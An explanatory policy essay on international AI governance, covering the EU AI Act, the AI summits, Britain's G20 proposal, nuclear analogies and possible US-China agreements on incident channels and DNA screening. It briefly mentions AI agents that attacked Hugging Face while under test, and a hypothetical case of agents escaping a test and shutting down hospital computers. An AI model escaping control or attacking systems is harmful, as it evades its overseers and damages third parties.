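Governments can agree on rules for reporting incidents quickly after a disaster. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, they adopted a convention that requires a state to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours. This requirement may be the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy, because it needs no inspectors. But other countries may find it harder to detect an AI incident that goes unreported. Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident, whereas the only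 clear record of what an AI agent did may be on its developer's servers.

Countries would also need to agree on what to report. Requiring a report every time someone got past a safeguard would make the serious cases hard to find, but requiring one only after actual harm would leave out near misses, such as a customer who almost obtained dangerous biological advice. Near misses probably need a separate, confidential channel.

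### Who can act on the results?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can either test the model or appoint outside experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

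The rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but it is less clear how far they apply to models that a company uses only internally. This gap is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. A recall also achieves little once people have downloaded a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice therefore encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release. By February 2026, 27 companies had signed up to the EU's voluntary codes, according to ANI's *AI Safety Connect Convenes 250 Global Leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

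The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

Yet the US government can act forcefully, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Anthropic's later promise of early access was only partly voluntary. Export controls let the government act within hours, but developers cannot know in advance which test result would lead to an order.

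A rule in one large market can change what companies do elsewhere, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. If a European test exposes a weakness and the developer fixes it in the model itself, customers in Brazil benefit too. The developer can also give the same test results to other governments that ask for them.

This works only if complying costs less than leaving the market or making a separate version for it. A developer would probably spend €20 million on tests to protect €2 billion in European sales. But a rule that delayed a worldwide launch by three months could cost far more, and the developer might launch later in Europe instead. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. European rules are therefore likely to spread tests and paperwork more easily than long delays.

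### What happened to safety at the summits?

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about safety. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments, and several governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes.

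France broadened the agenda at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The final declaration supported open-source AI for the public but did not address the risks specific to the most advanced models, according to Özcan and colleagues. It had 64 signatories, but Britain and the United States did not sign.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report (2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, was meant to inform the discussions. But much of the detailed work on safety took place at side events, one of which drew about 250 people from governments, companies and research groups.

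The summits dropped safety from their title and from the centre of their agenda, though technical cooperation continued. The Bletchley declaration was never binding, so this change did not end any system of enforcement. But the summits lost the attention of national leaders, who would have to approve anything stronger.

### The UN panel and Britain's plan for the G20

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence, which every member state can discuss at the dialogue. In November 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* suggested that the dialogue's new co-chairs use the panel's work to structure their next meeting. That could give governments a shared account of the risks, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can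 demand access to a model.

Britain is trying a smaller group, the G20. It consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and accounts for 85% of world economic output, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. Unlike the institutes' network, the G20 includes China.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles: people should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage risks, and the public should benefit. AISI was due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December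 2026.

Burnham takes the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as his model. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he praised the small working groups that drew up principles for each country to carry out. The G20 also set up the Financial Stability Board, which reviews whether its members follow agreed standards but cannot force them to.

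In finance, unlike in AI, most G20 countries already had regulators with legal power over their banks, and those regulators could carry out the principles. Britain has no equivalent for frontier models and plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain could more easily persuade other countries to inspect developers if it had already given its own institute that power.

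The American government is another obstacle. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, says that Washington resists international regulation and that few people know what form the compact will take. Politico expected no substantial step in Miami but thought private talks would follow. One official suggested a "coalition of the willing", which could act without the United States but would then leave out most of the leading developers.

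Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*. On 4 December King Charles presented a separate set of principles to executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies. Under these principles, developers and deployers would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. But the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

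### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI, which would spread the technology's benefits and certify countries' rules. He imagines it growing out of the institutes' network, first running tests, then monitoring safeguards agreed at the summits, and eventually inspecting data centres. The summits have turned away from safety since he wrote in 2024, which makes that path harder.

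Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of looking for a physical substance that is difficult to make.

| What inspectors look for | Can they detect it? | Can they count it? | Can someone copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Often, because it leaves traces on equipment | Yes, by weight | No |
| AI chips | Usually in large data centres, less often in small ones | Yes, by serial number | Only with an advanced factory |
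| Model weights | Rarely, unless someone publishes them | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Training methods | Only through people or documents | No | Yes, once someone explains them |

The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. That figure hardly changes, whereas a limit on AI computing power would need regular revision as training methods improved. An AI agency could also know a great deal about data centres and still miss a stolen model or a small biological model.

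The IAEA cannot punish a state, but it can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same arrangement would be weakest against those two countries, which are home to most frontier developers.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to penalize uncertified countries by barring them from importing advanced chips. It draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states give up nuclear weapons and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. The agreement would begin with a chip register, then add random audits and security features in the chips, and only later make imports depend on meeting the agency's standards.

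Chips have one advantage over uranium as a bargaining tool because they become outdated within a few years, so a buyer that breaks its promise is soon hurt by losing new supplies. But the threat of a cutoff is weaker if China can sell a good enough alternative. Unlike low-enriched reactor fuel, which is largely limited to peaceful uses, the same chip can help design a vaccine or train a forbidden model.

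The most demanding proposal is to halt advanced AI development altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a coalition led by the United States and China to do this. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. They believe it could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

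The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips could operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40% of their top speed, would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. The limits are strict enough to prohibit training a new model with as much computation as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

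The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because such research could make the limits useless. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because inspectors can weigh uranium but would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to learn whether a researcher had found a more efficient method. The restrictions could also cover much harmless computer science.

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would mean going without useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, and that a pause with China but without worldwide enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years. Even a perfect halt would leave today's models in use, so countries would still need patches and DNA screening, but it would limit how much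 worse cyber and biological risks became.

### National bodies and the countries without frontier developers

There is a good case for the American position at the Security Council that international bodies should only share best practices. Tests go out of date quickly, as AISI found when the best models completed all its longest cyber tasks. Cyber and biological tests also contain secrets that few governments would share with a body of nearly 200 members. Two institutes that trust each other can cooperate without a treaty, as Britain and Australia agreed to do in May.

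But even the ten members of the network took about 20 months to finish a first guide to fairly basic tests. Shared practices also don't compel a developer to hand over its model. Governments might sensibly leave test design to the institutes and agree on a few firm duties, such as access to models before release and prompt warnings to affected countries.

Countries without a frontier developer have reason to ask who would control such a system. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every member's documented role in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from checking answers to designing ten fraud tasks, but the paper found no record of it running a model. Its researchers were credited as co-authors, but that doesn't mean they could repeat the test.

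Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Those whose designers did not control the computing power, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. A company that offers free computing time can therefore bring more people into testing but still decide when the testing stops.

Richer countries have a similar problem. At a private meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, one adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser wanted such countries to form a coalition to gain influence. Dick Schoof of the Netherlands was more hopeful in New Delhi, pointing out that the AI supply chain depends on many countries. He could say this with some confidence because the Netherlands has ASML, a kind of chokepoint that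 Kenya lacks.

Adan and colleagues want access to come with control over what to test, how to test it, whether to publish and how long the work can continue. Kenya's institute would then need its own budget for computing power and a guaranteed right to query the models. Otherwise, if its researchers suspect a model gives dangerous answers in Kiswahili, they may have to ask an institute in Singapore or London to test it.

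## Can the United States and China cooperate while one denies the other chips?

The United States and China can probably cooperate on a few narrow subjects where each side gains from acting even if the other cheats. An agreement to slow AI development together is much harder, because chip controls are meant to keep China behind and China has little reason to agree to stay there. So far, the two governments have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how this would work.

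### Does a lead help or hurt cooperation?

Amodei thinks an American lead makes cooperation possible. He hopes slowing down could give developers "an extra year or two" to make models safe before they become dangerously capable. He accepts that China would have to take part eventually, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Fist and Khan also see a lead as a source of leverage and time. The leading country has something its rival wants, and it can wait if the rival refuses a deal.

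But it is hard for the United States to use its lead over China both as leverage and as time for safety work. Chips give it leverage only if it is willing to sell some in return for a promise, and each sale shortens the lead. If the lead is 12 months and the sales cut it to six, China's promise has to be worth more than the six months of safety work lost.

Amodei's critics reply that denying chips contributes to a security dilemma, in which China distrusts American safety proposals and builds its own chips. After Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. These critics want the United States to cooperate with China instead of denying it chips, but the United States could give up its lead first and get nothing in return.

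Others think the two policies can coexist, as they did in the Cold War. From 1949, Western countries used a committee called CoCom to keep computers and other advanced goods from the Soviet bloc. While the embargo was in force, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents that could look like an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, makes a similar argument. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that keeping people involved in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition".

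The comparison with the Cold War embargo on computers works better for some agreements than others. The Soviet Union already had a nuclear arsenal, so the embargo did not decide who would be ahead when it and the United States discussed nuclear weapons. Chip controls do affect who will be ahead in AI, which matters a great deal for an agreement on the pace of AI development but hardly at all for one on screening DNA orders.

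Events in November 2026 give some support to keeping cooperation separate from chip controls. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet on 19 November Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China may have held back for other reasons. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing needs Trump's goodwill to prevent further controls. If so, the talks depend on a personal relationship and may not outlast it.

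### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It included no way to verify compliance, but it required little of either side, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine.

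Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he hosted Xi at the White House, and by the end of the visit they had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

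These positions are compatible because a deal between two governments gives no power to a world body. After his next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, Trump said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails".

In September the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would reveal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

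The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their officials held a separate session. Press accounts of the summit mention neither a shared test nor an opening date for the channel.

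The main new result was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent announced on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

Bessent described it in two different ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. The first could forbid a ship from automatically shooting down an incoming missile, but the second probably would not. Either goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though that statement had an agreed text.

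### Two accounts of the same talks

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said that both leaders had agreed to use the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with its "next round" in November.

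The governments also disagree about when the talks began. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American government called the November session the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
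|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| First session | Due in November 2026 | Held in September 2026, during trade talks |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | People take part in any military decision | AI always remains under human control |
| Global rules | No world regulator | A central role for the UN |

The name probably matters least, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

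It matters more that AI safety is tied to trade. Negotiators who discuss AI safety and tariffs in the same meetings can easily use one as leverage over the other. Bessent's Treasury Department, which negotiates with China about AI risks, also helps decide which chips China can use. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule. The department's two roles could make a bargain easier to arrange, but they make AI risks and chip controls harder to keep apart.

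### What Chinese officials and scientists want

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate, but not from an inferior position. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to work together, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He wanted them to combine their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and to prevent misuse. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that the UN should play the central role in governing AI.

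China is also building its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members. By late November it had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Some countries, such as Kazakhstan, belong to both this organisation and the American-led Pax Silica. They could pass technical standards between the two groups, though neither group gives them power over Washington or Beijing.

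Scientists from China and the West have made more detailed proposals at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in 2023. Participants have included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that governments could verify and for developers to show that their models were safe before deploying them.

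These statements show that prominent Chinese scientists share many of the worries that American developers describe. They are weaker evidence of the Chinese government's views, because the participants cannot commit it to anything and people already concerned about AI are more likely to attend. Such meetings can still help prepare for agreements between governments. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, American and Soviet scientists discussed how to verify a nuclear test ban years before their governments agreed on one.

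### Three possible agreements

An agreement is easier to reach if both countries want the result, each can check that the other is complying, and a country that complies loses little if the other cheats. Here is how three proposals compare.

| Proposal | Do both gain? | Can each check the other? | Cost if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious AI incidents | Yes, because an accident could look like an attack | Partly, since victims may notice an attack but not its cause | Low, unless a false warning disguises a deliberate attack |
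| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Yes, because neither gains from a pandemic | Fairly well, using test orders | Low, because screening at home still helps |
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Yes, especially against terrorists | Poorly | Little military disadvantage, but possibly many deaths |

#### Notice of incidents

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials could mistake this for an attack by the US government unless they were warned. VOA quotes specialists on what a warning system would need. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, says each country must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for warning each other. Each would also need technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds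 that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, while the United States still has no general federal law of this kind. China would still have to decide which of those incidents to disclose to the United States.

A call would be useful even if each side sometimes lied. Suppose Chinese officials think that one in five attacks from American servers is deliberate. Suppose also that Washington calls after 80% of accidents and after 20% of deliberate attacks, when it falsely claims an accident. A call would cut the chance that the attack was deliberate from 20% to about 6%, while silence would raise it to 50%. A working channel would therefore make silence look suspicious and give an honest government more reason to call. If Washington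 called as often after deliberate attacks as after accidents, Beijing would learn nothing from a call. Technical details that help the victim stop the agents would be more convincing than an apology.

The channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

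#### Screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening is the strongest of the three proposals. Both countries could require it under their own laws, without sharing model weights, chips or military secrets. They could check each other's compliance by sending test orders to a random sample of suppliers. The orders would have to use harmless sequences that both governments had agreed should trigger an alarm, so that no test led to a dangerous shipment or broke export laws.

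If China failed to enforce its side, American screening would still stop some attackers and would not weaken the United States militarily. The bigger difficulty is that neither country has a universal screening mandate to offer, so an American negotiator who asked China for one now would be requesting a law that Congress has not yet passed.

#### A ban on AI-made weapons

The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids them to develop biological weapons by any means, including AI. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has also required every state to outlaw such weapons for terrorists and other non-state groups. A new ban in similar words would therefore prohibit nothing new, though it would add emphasis and perhaps some political pressure.

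It could add to the convention by covering AI models as well as weapons. Governments could promise to test whether frontier models help people make biological weapons, block the release of those that do, and restrict especially dangerous training data. The convention doesn't specifically require any of this. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent has said that future talks could address how to stop cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to private groups. The new duties would help most with that problem.

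But adding duties would make the ban harder to agree on. According to ABC News, China wants people around the world to use its open-weight models. A rule against releasing dangerous weights could therefore hurt China more than the United States, because American companies that keep their weights private could continue selling filtered access. China could reasonably suspect that a biological safety rule was meant to protect American products. Negotiators could reduce this suspicion by applying the same test to closed models and letting Chinese scientists help design it.

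Enforcing the ban against states would be harder still, because a secret weapons programme could look like vaccine research. But a state can have good reason to keep the promise even without proof that others are keeping it. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. The Soviet Union later ran a large secret programme in breach of the convention. This made the world more dangerous, but it didn't give the United States a good reason to start making biological weapons again, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

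### Bargaining with restrictions

Agreeing on the pace of AI development is a different kind of problem, because each country wants the other to slow down more than it wants to slow down itself. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", or further restrictions on China, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

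The reasoning is that China will compare a deal with what happens if it refuses. At present it can refuse and keep trying to catch up, but a credible threat of much tighter restrictions would make refusal less attractive. The threat would also have to come with an offer, because China has no reason to slow down if it expects the same restrictions either way.

Using chip controls as bargaining leverage could fail in several ways. The United States has already restricted advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access, so it has fewer new threats to make. It would need Dutch and Japanese help to carry out its strongest remaining threats, such as ending maintenance of the machines in Chinese chip factories. Congress may also soon write several controls into law. That would make them more credible, but a president who could not lift them would have less to offer China in return.

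China can make threats too. It suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November. Its controls on rare earths could also hurt American manufacturers much sooner than losing access to chips would stop Chinese AI development.

The hardest part of a mutual slowdown is agreeing on what "mutual" means. If both countries slowed equally from where they are now, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If China could catch up during the slowdown, the United States would lose the lead that Bessent says it must keep. A possible compromise is to limit only the most dangerous research and let China advance in everything else. Both sides would then have to check what researchers were working on, and the tools for that are not ready.

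Threats are less suited to agreements that both countries have their own reasons to want, such as incident warnings and DNA screening. If Washington used either as a bargaining tool, China could suspend it during the next dispute over chips.

### What happens if the other side cheats?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt unverified promises between these two governments. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would steal business secrets through cyberattacks for commercial gain. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese attacks on American companies for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, which China denied. The understanding on military AI is even less precise, and a violation might not be visible until a war had begun.

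Mistrust also affects how each government interprets the evidence. Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, but OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A government that assumes every such attack comes from a Chinese model could misjudge the incidents the channel is meant to address.

Some agreements do not depend on trust. The invented scores below illustrate the difference between screening DNA orders and pausing AI development. A country loses one point by screening but avoids four points of harm from attackers who buy DNA domestically. If the other country also screens, the first country avoids three more points of harm.

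| What a country does | Its score if the other country keeps the agreement | Its score if the other country cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Screens DNA orders | 6 | 3 |
| Does not screen | 3 | 0 |
| Pauses AI development | 5 | −4 |
| Carries on | 6 | 0 |

Each country is better off screening, whether or not the other does. Each is also better off continuing AI development whether or not the other pauses, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a race. A pause therefore needs reliable verification and a penalty for cheating. Screening is worth starting without either, though checks would help show that it was working.

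The scores for a pause could be wrong. A government that thinks racing is likely to end in disaster for everyone would give "carries on" a very low score in both columns, and might pause alone. Neither the United States nor China has offered to do so.

An agreement on screening can help even though each country already benefits from screening on its own. In these scores, each country gets three points from its own screening and three more from the other's, so a joint commitment doubles its benefit. Governments also put off useful work when the danger seems remote, and a mutual promise would give American and Chinese officials a deadline for writing their screening laws.
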